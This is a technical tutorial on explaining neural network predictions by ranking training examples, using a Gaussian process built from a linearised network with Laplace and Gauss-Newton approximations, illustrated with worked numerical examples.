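# Explaining neural network predictions by training examples through a Gaussian process view

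## Training examples as explanations, and the ideas needed to follow them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets using examples with known answers. Suppose a network has learned to tell handwritten 4s from handwritten 9s using a few thousand labelled images. It is then given a new 4 whose top strokes nearly touch, and classifies it as a 9. An example-based (or instance-based) explanation accounts for that mistake by pointing to training images, such as some 9s with angular tops or a mislabelled 4.

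One way to find such images is to rewrite the trained network, close to its final parameters, as a Gaussian process, a model that predicts by comparing a new input with its training examples. Part of the network's output then becomes a sum with one term for each training image, and sorting the terms by size ranks the images as possible explanations for the "9". Whether to trust this ranking depends on what the terms measure, which takes some technical background to explain.

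### Explaining by examples and explaining by features

Most explanation methods use the input instead. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) describes feature attribution as a group of methods that assign each input feature, such as a pixel in an image, its contribution to a chosen prediction. The simplest such method, the saliency map, scores each pixel by how fast the output changes when the pixel changes. It needs only one forward pass through the network for the prediction and one backward pass for the derivatives. For the misread 4, the map might highlight the narrow gap at the top.

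That is useful, but it doesn't explain why a narrow gap should count in favour of a 9. The network learned this from its training images, which a saliency map doesn't show. An example-based explanation does show training images, but it can put one of a 9 next to the misread 4 without marking which stroke they share. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) therefore combines the two approaches to find the important features inside the important training images.

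*Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (2025) contrasts feature attribution with example attribution. Feature attribution gives the features values that add up to the prediction. Example attribution gives the training examples weights so that the weighted sum of their labels equals the prediction. The paper recommends example attribution especially where the features mean little to a person, as is the case with single pixels. Scores on training examples can be positive or negative, because a training image may support the predicted label or oppose it. An opposing image is typically one that the model treats as similar to the new image but that has a different label.

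The images "behind" a prediction may be those with the largest terms in some sum that equals the prediction, or those whose removal would have changed the prediction if the network had been trained again without them. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) surveys methods that use the second meaning, which it calls influence. It traces the idea to the 1970s, when statisticians wanted to know how far a single odd data point could shift a fitted line. Measuring one data point's influence exactly can require repeating all of training, so most methods only estimate it. Reading off the terms of a sum over training points takes far less computation, but those terms are not the same quantity as influence.

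### The network, its loss and where training stops

The network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input (here the image) and θ is the list of all parameters. For a yes/no question, its output f(x), which many papers call the logit, is a single number that can take any real value. A fixed S-shaped function turns the output into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). If 9 is coded as label 1 and 4 as label 0, an output of 0 gives even odds, and an output of about 1.39 gives a probability of 0.8 that the image is a 9. The explanations discussed here divide up the output rather than the probability, because only the output is a sum of contributions.

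The training loss measures how badly the network is doing. It is computed from the likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to the actual labels in the training set. If the network gives a 9 a probability of 0.8 of being a 9, the likelihood for that example is 0.8 and its negative logarithm is 0.22. If the probability were only 0.1, the negative logarithm would be 2.3. The model treats examples as independent, so their likelihoods multiply and their negative logarithms add up to the training loss. For yes/no labels, this is the cross-entropy loss. For continuous labels with Gaussian noise around the network's output, it is squared error, up to a scale factor and a constant.

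To this loss, training usually adds a penalty on large parameters, known as weight decay. The full objective is then

L(θ) = −Σ_i log p(y_i | f(x_i; θ)) + (δ/2) ‖θ‖²

where y_i is the label of training example i, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and δ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty has a second reading in probability theory. Suppose that before seeing any data one held each parameter to be a draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and precision δ, precision being one over the variance. The negative logarithm of that prior is exactly (δ/2)‖θ‖² plus a constant. So minimising L gives the most probable parameters under the prior and the data together. With δ = 10, the prior puts each parameter within about 0.32 of zero two times in three. Few people hold such a belief about the inside of a network, and Immer (2020), in *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton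 Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks*, defends the Gaussian only as a fairly agnostic default. The reading matters here because it lets the tools of Gaussian processes, which all start from a prior, apply to a network that somebody trained in the ordinary way.

Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss L. A stationary point θ* is a set of parameters at which the gradient of L is zero, so a small change to any parameter leaves the loss unchanged to first order. The goal is to reach a stationary point that is also a local minimum, but real training runs get close to one without reaching it exactly.

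The residual r_i of a training point is the slope of its log likelihood with respect to the network's output. For a yes/no label, this is the label minus the predicted probability. Suppose a network separates 9s (label 1) from 4s (label 0) and gives an image probability 0.8 of being a 9. The residual is 0.2 if the image is a 9 and −0.8 if it is a 4. The sign gives the direction in which changing the output would fit the label better, and the size shows how far the prediction is from the label. For continuous labels, the residual is the label minus the output, divided by the noise variance. Some papers use the slope of the loss instead of the log likelihood, which flips every sign. With weight decay, the residuals at a stationary point cannot all be zero unless the parameters are too, because the gradient of the log likelihood must balance the gradient of the penalty, and it is zero when all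 the residuals are zero.

### Kernels and Gaussian process regression

A kernel κ(x, x') is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number, interpreted as their similarity. A common choice is the squared exponential, exp(−½|x − x'|²), which equals 1 when the inputs coincide, 0.61 when they lie one unit apart and 0.14 at two units. For a function to be a kernel, its table of pairwise values must be positive definite for any set of inputs, which means that no choice of coefficients c_i makes the sum of c_i c_j κ(x_i, x_j) negative. This condition guarantees that each input can be turned into a list of numbers, its feature vector, such that κ(x, x') is the inner product of the two lists, computed by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Inner products can be negative, so although the squared exponential is always positive, other kernels can give two inputs a negative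 similarity.

A Gaussian process uses a kernel to describe a distribution over functions. The standard definition is a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, chapter *Regression*). Here the random variables are the values of an unknown function at different inputs, and the kernel gives their covariance. When κ(x, x') is large, the function values at x and x' tend to rise and fall together. Learning consists of conditioning on the training labels, which means keeping the functions that fit them and discounting those that do not. The result at a new input x* is a Gaussian distribution whose mean serves as the prediction.

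Its formula is short. Let K be the table of kernel values among the training points and σ² the noise variance of the labels. Find the weights a_i that solve (K + σ²I)a = y, where I is the identity matrix, so that σ² simply gets added along the diagonal of K. If the prior mean is zero, the mean prediction is

f̄(x*) = Σ_i a_i κ(x*, x_i)

For example, suppose three training points A, B and C have labels 2, 1 and −3. Each point has kernel value 1 with itself, A and B have kernel value 0.5 with each other, and C has kernel value 0 with both. With σ² = 0.5, the equations for the weights are 1.5a_A + 0.5a_B = 2, 0.5a_A + 1.5a_B = 1 and 1.5a_C = −3. The table gives the weights that solve these equations, each training point's kernel value with a new input x*, and the resulting terms.

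| Training point | Label | Importance weight a_i | κ(x*, x_i) | Contribution a_i κ(x*, x_i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| C | −3 | −2.00 | 0.1 | −0.20 |

The prediction is 1.00 + 0.15 − 0.20 = 0.95, and nearly all of it comes from A. C has by far the largest weight but contributes little here because x* does not resemble it. C would dominate the prediction for an input close to it.

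B's label is half of A's, but its weight is only a fifth of A's. If B were the only training point, its weight would be 1/1.5, or about 0.67. It drops to 0.25 because A resembles B, so A's term already supplies most of B's label and B's weight reflects only what is left over. The model's prediction at B is 1.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.875, which is 0.125 below the label. Dividing this residual by the noise variance of 0.5 gives B's weight of 0.25. The same relation holds for A and C, because rearranging the equation for the weights gives σ²a = y − Ka, where Ka is the list of predictions at the training points.

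The 0.95 can also be divided by label. As Rasmussen and Williams point out, the mean is also a linear combination of the labels, with coefficients that depend only on the inputs. In this sum, A contributes 0.90, B contributes 0.25 and C contributes −0.20. The total is the same, but B's contribution is two thirds larger than before. So even with three points and no approximation in the model, we can't say how much of the prediction is due to B without specifying which sum we mean.

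A Gaussian process can also have a nonzero prior mean m(x). The prediction is then m(x*) plus a sum of the same form, with weights computed from y_i − m(x_i) instead of the labels y_i, so the training points account only for the difference between the prediction and m(x*).

A model that is linear in its parameters and has weight decay is a Gaussian process. Suppose f(x) = φ(x)·w, where φ(x) is a fixed feature vector for x and the parameters w have a Gaussian prior with mean zero and precision δ, the strength of the weight decay. The values of f at different inputs are then jointly Gaussian, and their covariance, φ(x)·φ(x')/δ, is the kernel. A neural network is not linear in its parameters, but it is approximately linear close to θ*, with the derivatives of its output with respect to the parameters as the feature vector.

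### Why a sum over training points is enough

The representer theorem gives conditions under which a function defined for every possible image needs only one number per training image. Suppose we search all the functions that a kernel can build, including weighted sums of kernels centred on inputs outside the training set, for the one that minimises a loss plus a penalty. If the loss depends only on the function's values at the training points, and the penalty grows with the function's size as measured by the kernel, then the best function is always a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training points, with one weight for each.

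The short proof in *A Generalized Representer Theorem* (Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola, 2001) splits any candidate function into a weighted sum of kernels at the training points and a remainder at right angles to all of those kernels. The remainder is zero at every training point, so it doesn't change the loss, but it adds to the function's size and so to the penalty. The best function therefore has no remainder.

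The theorem holds for almost any loss, including those for yes/no classification. For squared error and a squared penalty, the best function is also the mean prediction of Gaussian process regression, when the penalty matches the noise variance. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernels*, credit this equivalence to Kimeldorf and Wahba (1970). Neither result applies directly to a neural network, because the theorem needs a kernel that stays fixed while the weights are found, and a network keeps changing the features by which it compares images as it trains.

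### Where the idea came from

Prediction with Gaussian processes goes back at least to Wiener and Kolmogorov in the 1940s, and geostatisticians used it under the name of kriging before Williams and Rasmussen brought it into machine learning in 1996, inspired partly by a link to neural networks of infinite size. Khan, Abedi and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes*, found a link for networks of ordinary size. They used the trained parameters to build a Gaussian process whose kernel compares inputs through the network's derivatives. They remarked that this view could help in understanding relationships between data examples, though their Gaussian process predicts a transformed version of the labels and cannot directly replace the network. Alexander Immer, who co-wrote the paper, reworked the construction in a master's thesis the following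 year so that it applies to the network's own output. In Section 5.3 of the thesis, Immer interprets each term in the sum over training points, with a_i as the importance of a training image and κ(x*, x_i) as its similarity to the new one, and tests this on a small network that tells 4s from 9s.

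## How a trained network becomes a Gaussian process

A model that is linear in its parameters and has a Gaussian prior on them is a Gaussian process, so the conversion starts by replacing the trained network with a linear model that agrees with it at θ*. With the prior, this linear model becomes a Gaussian process that keeps the likelihood from training. A Laplace approximation then turns this Gaussian process model into ordinary Gaussian process regression. Immer's thesis separates linearisation from the Laplace approximation, which earlier work had applied jointly. The separation matters because linearising changes the model, while the Laplace step only approximates the model's posterior, the distribution over parameters after seeing the data.

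### The tangent to the network at θ*

Close to θ*, a first-order Taylor expansion of the network in its parameters gives

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ*) + J(x)(θ − θ*)

The Jacobian J(x) is the row of derivatives of the output at x with respect to every parameter, taken at θ*. The new model is linear in θ but not in x, because f(x; θ*) and J(x) still depend nonlinearly on the image. J(x) serves as the feature vector, so a network with a million parameters describes each image by a million numbers. Each number is the rate at which the output for that image changes as one parameter changes.

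To see what each step does, we can work through a small network by hand. Let f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x), where x is a single number. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, ·), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose we train this network with squared error, noise variance 1 and weight decay δ = 0.5 on two points: x = 1 with label 1.1, and x = 2 with label 2.2. The loss is lowest at w₁ = w₂ = 1, where the outputs are 1 and 2 and the residuals are 0.1 and 0.2. A product w₁w₂ of 1.1 would fit both labels exactly, but weight decay reduces it to 1.

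For positive x, both derivatives equal x, so J(x) = (x, x). The tangent model is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)x, and the network is w₁w₂x. With both parameters at 1.1, the tangent model gives 1.20x and the network gives 1.21x. With both at 2, they give 3x and 4x, so the tangent model approximates the network well only near the trained values.

### What the Gauss-Newton approximation drops

The Laplace approximation needs the second derivatives of the loss, which measure how sharply the loss curves around θ*. By the chain rule, the slope of one example's log likelihood with respect to the parameters is r_i J(x_i)ᵀ, the residual times the Jacobian. A change in the parameters moves both factors, so differentiating again produces two terms. Let H(x) be the matrix of second derivatives of the network's output with respect to the parameters. Let the curvature Λ_i be the second derivative of the negative log likelihood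 with respect to the output, which is 1/σ² for squared error and p(1 − p) for a yes/no label. The Hessian, the full matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, is then

∇²L(θ*) = Σ_i Λ_i J(x_i)ᵀJ(x_i) − Σ_i r_i H(x_i) + δI

The generalised Gauss-Newton approximation drops the middle sum, partly because H(x) has an entry for every pair of parameters and so takes a lot of computation. The middle sum can also make the loss curve downwards in some direction, and then the inverse of the Hessian cannot serve as the covariance of a Gaussian. The remaining two terms always curve upwards. They also need only first derivatives of the network, which helps with ReLU networks, whose second derivatives do not exist everywhere.

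Linearising the network first also gives the Gauss-Newton approximation. At θ*, the linearised model has the same outputs and Jacobians as the network, and so the same residuals and curvatures, but its second derivatives in θ are zero. Its exact Hessian is therefore the Gauss-Newton matrix of the original network. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, conclude that the approximation is best understood as a change of model. *NestyNet. II. Coherent Function-Space Posteriors from Scientific Neural Surrogates* (2026) traces the interpretation of a Gauss-Newton solution as Bayesian inference in a locally linear model to David MacKay's work in 1992.

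*Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) points out that the Gauss-Newton matrix depends on where the network ends and the loss begins. With yes/no labels, one could take the tangent to the probability instead of the logit, which would change the dropped term. Here the network ends at the logit, which is the quantity that the explanation divides up.

### When the dropped term is small

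The middle sum multiplies residuals by second derivatives of the output, so it is zero if either factor is zero. Immer and colleagues consider zero residuals unrealistic and undesirable, because a perfect fit to the training labels suggests overfitting. With yes/no labels, a residual can approach zero but never reach it. The second derivatives are zero for every input only if the network is linear in its parameters.

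Between these extremes, *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) gives a bound for squared error. If the second-derivative matrix of every output has norm at most C, the error of the Gauss-Newton matrix is at most C times the sum of the absolute residuals. In the two-parameter network, C is 2 and the absolute residuals sum to 0.3, so the bound is 0.6, compared with an actual error of 0.5.

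Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, list three situations in which the dropped term matters less:

- The network fits nearly all its training examples, so the residuals are close to zero.
- The network uses ReLUs or other piecewise-linear units. The second derivatives within a layer are then zero, though those between layers need not be.
- The network is so wide, relative to the complexity of the data, that its output stays close to linear in the parameters throughout training.

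The two-parameter network falls under the second of these. Its output changes linearly when only w₁ or only w₂ changes, but changing both brings in their product. The table gives the curvature of the network's loss in two directions, with and without the dropped term.

| Direction of change | Full Hessian | Gauss-Newton |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ and w₂ rise together | 10 | 10.5 |
| w₁ rises as w₂ falls | 1 | 0.5 |

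When the parameters move in opposite directions, their product stays the same to first order, so the tangent model's output does not change and its only curvature comes from the weight decay. The real network's output falls slightly, to (1 − t²)x after a step of t in each parameter, which worsens the fit. Gauss-Newton therefore halves the curvature in this direction and doubles the variance that a Laplace approximation gives it. Even at an exact minimum such as θ*, the term that Gauss-Newton drops need not be negligible, because with weight decay the residuals have to balance the penalty. In this network, that balance makes the dropped term exactly as large as δ.

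The predictions are affected much less. The tangent model's outputs don't depend on the direction with the wrong variance, and the variance of its output at any positive x is only about 5% too low. The error could be larger in a larger network. *NestyNet. II* checks the tangent model by computing the ratio of the first-order to the second-order change in the function along each direction of the posterior. The tangent is unreliable in directions where this ratio is low. In the example, the ratio is zero for the direction in which the parameters move oppositely.

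*Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) argues that researchers should not ignore the dropped term, since it is the only part of the Hessian with second-order information about the network's features. But the approximation matters less for explanations by training examples than for uncertainty, because it affects the spread of the Gaussian over parameters, and the explanation uses only the mean prediction.

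### From a prior on parameters to a prior on functions

Now give the parameters of the tangent model the Gaussian prior that weight decay implies, with mean zero and precision δ. As in any linear model with such a prior, the outputs are jointly Gaussian. Their mean comes from setting θ to zero in the formula for the tangent, and their covariance comes from the part that varies with θ:

m(x) = f(x; θ*) − J(x)θ*

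κ(x, x') = J(x)J(x')ᵀ/δ

The prior mean m(x) is the offset in the output that a sum over training points will leave out. Two images are similar under the kernel κ if the same small changes to the parameters would move both outputs in the same direction. For positive inputs, the two-parameter network has m(x) = x − 2x = −x and κ(x, x') = 2xx'/0.5 = 4xx'.

The offset depends on where the prior is centred. If the prior had mean μ₀, the prior mean of the function would be f_lin(x; μ₀), the height of the tangent at μ₀. If the prior were centred on the trained parameters, its mean function would already equal the network's output before the training points contributed anything. *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026), which applies these methods to a problem in particle physics, uses a Gaussian process with the network's output as its prior mean. Ordinary weight decay pulls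 parameters towards zero, so a prior centred at zero matches ordinary training.

The strength of the prior must also match the weight decay used in training. Otherwise, according to *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026), the trained parameters are not the most probable ones under the prior. Training code usually averages the loss over examples instead of summing it. As Immer and colleagues note, the weight-decay factor in the code is then δ/N for N training examples, so a factor of 0.0001 with 10,000 examples means δ = 1.

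"Prior" is a slightly odd name here, because m and κ both depend on θ*, which was found by training on the labels. Immer describes two roles for the Gaussian prior. During training it is a regulariser, which helps determine θ* and therefore the features J(x). Afterwards it is a probability distribution over the parameters of a linear model whose features are fixed. So the Gaussian process uses the training labels twice, first through its features and then when it is conditioned on the data.

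### From the network's likelihood to Gaussian noise

With squared error, the conversion is already complete, since the tangent model has a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise. With yes/no labels, the prior is Gaussian but the likelihood is still the S-shaped one, and the posterior has no simple formula. Immer calls this intermediate model a generalised Gaussian process model. The Laplace approximation makes it tractable by replacing each example's log likelihood with a quadratic that has the same value, slope and second derivative at the trained output. Write f_i for the trained output at example i. Then

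log p(y_i | f) ≈ constant + r_i(f − f_i) − ½Λ_i(f − f_i)²

Completing the square turns the right-hand side into a constant minus ½Λ_i(f − z_i)², where z_i = f_i + r_i/Λ_i. This is the log likelihood of a Gaussian measurement of f with value z_i and noise variance 1/Λ_i, so each yes/no label becomes a numerical target with its own noise level.

In the earlier example of a handwritten 4 (label 0), the network gives a probability of 0.8 that the image is a 9, so the output is 1.39 and the residual is −0.8. The curvature is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which gives a target of 1.39 − 5 = −3.61 and a noise variance of 6.25. The standard deviation is 2.5, so the target is two standard deviations below the output, and the image pulls the output strongly toward the correct label. For a 9 with probability 0.99, the output is 4.60 and the target is 5.61, but the standard deviation is about 10. Such an image barely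 constrains the output, because the S-shaped curve is nearly flat there and large changes in the output hardly affect the probability.

If θ* is a stationary point, the posterior of this regression at a new input x* is Gaussian, with

mean f(x*; θ*)

variance κ(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + Λ⁻¹)⁻¹k*

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between training points, k* lists the kernel values between x* and each training point, and Λ⁻¹ is the diagonal matrix of noise variances 1/Λ_i. The mean equals the network's output, and the variance provides an uncertainty estimate that the network alone does not.

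Training rarely stops at an exact stationary point. *laplax* (2025) notes that the linearised approach still gives a positive-definite covariance at any parameter values when the regulariser is strictly convex, as weight decay is. The mean is more sensitive to where training stops. Immer and colleagues show that one can then solve the linear model's training problem, which is convex and therefore much easier than the network's, but the solution generally lies away from θ*. The resulting Gaussian process is self-consistent, but its mean no longer exactly matches the network's output.

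### The theorems of 2019 and 2020

Khan and colleagues proved an earlier version of this result, which applies the Gauss-Newton and Laplace approximations together. Both give a Gaussian over the parameters with mean θ* and covariance equal to the inverse of the Gauss-Newton matrix, including the δI from the prior. Their Theorem 1 states that, at a local minimum of the loss, this Gaussian is the exact posterior of the linear regression

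ỹ = J(x)θ + noise, with noise variance 1/Λ_i at example i

where θ has the weight-decay prior and the target for example i is ỹ_i = J(x_i)θ* + r_i/Λ_i. (Khan and colleagues define the residual with the opposite sign, so the formula in their paper has a minus.) The proof expands the exponent of the Gaussian in powers of θ. The zero gradient at θ* lets them write the linear part as a sum over examples, and completing the square for each example then produces its target. Every Λ_i must be positive, which holds for squared error and cross-entropy.

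The equivalent Gaussian process has prior mean zero and kernel J(x)J(x')ᵀ/δ. The transformed labels ỹ_i = z_i − m(x_i) already have the offset m(x_i) subtracted, so the process predicts J(x*)θ* at a new input x*. This generally differs from the network's output f(x*; θ*). For squared error, Khan and colleagues recover the network's prediction in an appendix by adding back the offset f(x*; θ*) − J(x*)θ*.

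Immer's Theorems 3.1 and 3.2 use the real labels. In Theorem 3.1, the Laplace approximation to the tangent model equals the exact posterior of a linear regression in which each label y_i is Gaussian, with mean p_i + Λ_i J(x_i)(θ − θ*) and variance Λ_i, where p_i is the network's predicted mean for that example. Theorem 3.2 gives the same result for functions instead of parameters. For a yes/no label, the variance Λ_i = p_i(1 − p_i) is the label's own variance, so at θ* the Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the Bernoulli distribution it replaces. Λ_i J(x_i) is the derivative of the predicted probability, so the regression linearizes that probability instead of the network's output before the sigmoid.

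The table compares the models for yes/no labels, with p(x) for the predicted probability and Λ(x) for p(x)(1 − p(x)).

| Model | Prior mean | Kernel | Target | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 (2019) | 0 | J(x)J(x')ᵀ/δ | J(x_i)θ* + r_i/Λ_i | Gaussian, variance 1/Λ_i |
| Intermediate model (2020) | f(x; θ*) − J(x)θ* | J(x)J(x')ᵀ/δ | y_i | The network's own likelihood |
| Theorem 3.2 (2020) | p(x) − Λ(x)J(x)θ* | Λ(x)J(x)J(x')ᵀΛ(x')/δ | y_i | Gaussian, variance Λ_i |

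Theorem 3.2 and the intermediate model give consistent descriptions of the same approximation on different scales. Under Theorem 3.2, the misread 4 has label 0, predicted mean 0.8 and noise variance 0.16, so the label is two standard deviations from the prediction, as the target of −3.61 was in the intermediate model. But the scale affects which images count as similar. The kernel of Theorem 3.2 shrinks whenever the network is confident about either image, so it mixes similarity with confidence. The intermediate model's kernel has no such factor, and it is used to divide the logit among the training examples.

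The intermediate model is also better for prediction. Theorem 3.2 treats a yes/no label as Gaussian, which gives some probability to impossible labels such as 0.4 or 1.3. Immer therefore recommends predicting with the intermediate model and using the Gaussian version as a second choice.

The two-parameter network shows the difference in prior means. Its transformed targets are 2.1 and 4.2, so the weights satisfy 5a₁ + 8a₂ = 2.1 and 8a₁ + 17a₂ = 4.2. The solution is a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.2, the same as the residuals. At x* = 3, the kernel values are 12 and 24, so the contributions are 1.2 and 4.8. The zero-mean process of Theorem 1 predicts their sum, 6, but the network's output is 3. Immer's version adds the prior mean of −3 and predicts −3 + 6 = 3, which matches the network's output.

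### The same kernel in networks of infinite width

The older and better-known links between neural networks and Gaussian processes concern networks with infinitely many units per layer. In the 1990s, Radford Neal considered networks with random parameters. The output of such a network is a sum of small random contributions, one from each hidden unit, and it tends towards a Gaussian as the number of units grows. As the width goes to infinity, the outputs at different inputs form a Gaussian process. Its kernel, called the neural network Gaussian process kernel, is the covariance between outputs over random draws of the parameters, and involves no training.

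Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel in 2018 to describe how training changes the function a network computes. This kernel is the inner product J(x)J(x')ᵀ, without the factor 1/δ. According to *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025), in the limit of infinitely wide layers, the kernel at initialisation does not depend on the random draw and stays constant during training, and the tangent at the initial parameters describes the network exactly.

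Khan and colleagues arrive at the same kernel by approximating a posterior. Their version does not require infinite width, because they take the tangent at the end of training, where it matches the trained network by construction. A finite network's kernel can change a great deal during training. In the two-parameter example, the neural tangent kernel is (w₁² + w₂²)xx' for positive inputs and positive w₁. If both parameters start at 0.1, it grows from 0.02xx' to 2xx'. In a larger network, the kernel can change in shape as well as scale, so that two images become more alike relative to a third. Immer and colleagues expect the features at the trained parameters to represent the data better than those at a random start, but they do not test this.

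A theorem about the infinite-width kernel need not hold for the finite-network kernel used in these explanations. Khan and colleagues expect the two to have similar properties, but the infinite-width results rely on a kernel that does not change, while the finite kernel is interesting as an explanation because it adapts to the labels. Recent applications tend to use the finite version. For example, *AdaptNTK* (2026) uses the kernel of a finite, trained network as the covariance of a Gaussian process to estimate the uncertainty of neural network potentials, which model the energy of a group of atoms.

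*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) studies an ensemble of infinitely wide classifiers trained with regularisation from different random initial parameters. Its Gaussian approximation to the spread of their outputs has the same mean as a Laplace approximation with the neural tangent kernel, but the Laplace approximation always has greater uncertainty.

### Predicting with the tangent model

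If the Gauss-Newton step changes the model, predictions should come from the tangent model, not the original network. Immer and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained a convolutional network, used the two approximations to build a Gaussian over its parameters, and averaged predictions over draws from this Gaussian. Accuracy was 21.74% with the original network and 81.37% with the tangent model, slightly above the 80.92% of the trained network alone.

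A smaller experiment in the same paper shows why the gap can be so large. It uses the two-parameter model 5 tanh(wx + b), with labels that switch from 0 to 1 as x increases. The true posterior puts almost no probability on negative slopes w, but the approximate Gaussian is symmetric and too wide, so some draws have a negative slope. Those draws reverse the prediction in the original model. The tangent model instead extrapolates linearly from θ*, and its predictions stay sensible.

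The Gaussian process version reached 81.01% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using only 3,200 training images. It was also better calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.017, compared with 0.066 for the trained network. These results support using the tangent model for uncertainty. They are weaker evidence about explanations, because the tangent model's mean output equals the network's by construction, so it would be accurate even if the individual terms in the sum were uninformative.

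Only a subset of the images was used, to limit computation. For a network with one output, N training examples and P parameters, the Gaussian process requires inverting an N × N matrix, which takes on the order of N³ operations. Working with the parameters directly takes on the order of P³ operations. The Gaussian process therefore takes less computation when the network has more parameters than there are training images, but both approaches become impractical with a large dataset.

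Scannell, Mereu and colleagues (2024), in *Function-space Parameterization of Neural Networks for Sequential Learning*, found a way to summarise all the training data at a small number of inputs, known as inducing points. To add new data without retraining, which is difficult if the mean is fixed at the network's output, they use the cruder linearisation f(x) ≈ J(x)θ*. This linearisation sets the prior mean to zero and leaves the labels' influence in the weights, which brings back the discrepancy in Theorem 1. For the two-parameter network at x* = 3, their approximation gives 6 instead of 3.

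The weights are the slopes of the log likelihood at the trained outputs, the same residuals as before. The method compresses the data by multiplying each training point's residual by its kernel values with the inducing points and summing the results over all training points. Each point's contribution can therefore be recovered separately. The residuals stay the same, but the kernel between x* and a training image is replaced by an approximation that compares the two only through their similarities to the inducing points.

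## When the sum over training points equals the prediction

At a stationary point θ*, the mean of the Gaussian process equals the network's output. This mean is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of kernel values, and only the weighted sum serves as an explanation. The weighted sum also follows directly from the zero gradient at θ*, without a Gaussian process, and this derivation makes it easier to check what the terms add up to.

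### From a zero gradient to a sum

The gradient of the training loss has two parts. Training example i contributes −r_i J(x_i)ᵀ, and weight decay contributes δθ. At a stationary point the two parts cancel, so

δθ* = Σ_i r_i J(x_i)ᵀ

The trained parameters are therefore a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors. Dividing by δ and multiplying by the Jacobian of a new input x* gives

J(x*)θ* = Σ_i r_i J(x*)J(x_i)ᵀ/δ

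The product of Jacobians divided by δ is the kernel, so

J(x*)θ* = Σ_i r_i κ(x*, x_i)

These steps are exact for a network of any size and for any new input, even if θ* is not a minimum. With ten digits instead of two classes, each residual becomes a list of ten numbers and each kernel value becomes a ten-by-ten table. A training image's contribution to one digit's logit is that digit's row of the table multiplied by the list of residuals.

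The Gaussian process gives the same weights. Its regression has targets z_i = f_i + r_i/Λ_i and prior mean f_i − J(x_i)θ*, so the weights a_i solve

(K + Λ⁻¹)a = b, where b_i = J(x_i)θ* + r_i/Λ_i

The sum just derived implies that the list of values J(x_i)θ* equals Kr, where r is the list of residuals, so the right-hand side is (K + Λ⁻¹)r. The matrix K + Λ⁻¹ is invertible because every noise variance 1/Λ_i is positive. Therefore a = r, and the curvatures Λ_i do not appear in the importance weights.

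### What the sum leaves out

In the section on explaining predictions, Immer writes the prediction as the sum alone (equation 5.2 of the thesis). That is the formula for a Gaussian process with prior mean zero, but the process that Immer derives earlier in the thesis has the offset as its prior mean. The full equation is

f(x*) = [f(x*) − J(x*)θ*] + Σ_i r_i κ(x*, x_i)

Equation 5.2 is correct only if the offset, in square brackets, is zero.

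The training points' contributions add up to J(x*)θ*, the rate at which the output changes when all the parameters grow in proportion. If J(x*)θ* is 6, increasing every parameter by 1% raises the output by about 0.06. This rate may or may not equal the output.

The sum over training points equals the prediction for a model that is linear in its parameters, f(x) = φ(x)·θ. Its Jacobian is φ(x), so J(x)θ = f(x) and the offset is zero. This covers ordinary linear and logistic regression, as well as a network in which training adjusts only a linear last layer.

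The smallest example with a nonzero offset is f(x) = θ₁θ₂x. Its Jacobian is (θ₂x, θ₁x), so J(x)θ = 2θ₁θ₂x, which is twice the output. For positive inputs, the two-parameter ReLU network in the previous section computes this same function. That is why the network's contributions of 1.2 and 4.8 added up to 6 when its output was 3.

The same thing happens in any network whose output scales as a fixed power L of the parameters, so that f(x; cθ) = c^L f(x; θ) for every positive c. (L is a number here, not the loss.) Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives Euler's identity,

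J(x)θ = L f(x; θ)

If a network's output is homogeneous of degree L in its parameters, meaning that multiplying them all by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L, the contributions add up to L times the output and the offset is −(L − 1) times the output. A ReLU network without biases has this property, with L equal to the number of layers. Multiplying one layer's weights by c multiplies that layer's result by c, and the ReLU preserves the factor because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z). *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) lists the components that generally break the identity: biases, normalisation, standard attention, and skip connections that join paths of different degree.

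For networks that do satisfy it, the repair is to divide every contribution by L. The terms then add up to the output, with no offset. For squared error with noise variance σ², the result is again a kernel regression with prior mean zero, but with L times the noise variance:

f(x*) = k*ᵀ(K + Lσ²I)⁻¹y

In the two-parameter network, the weights fall from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.05 and 0.1. The contributions at x* = 3 become 0.6 and 2.4, which add up to 3.

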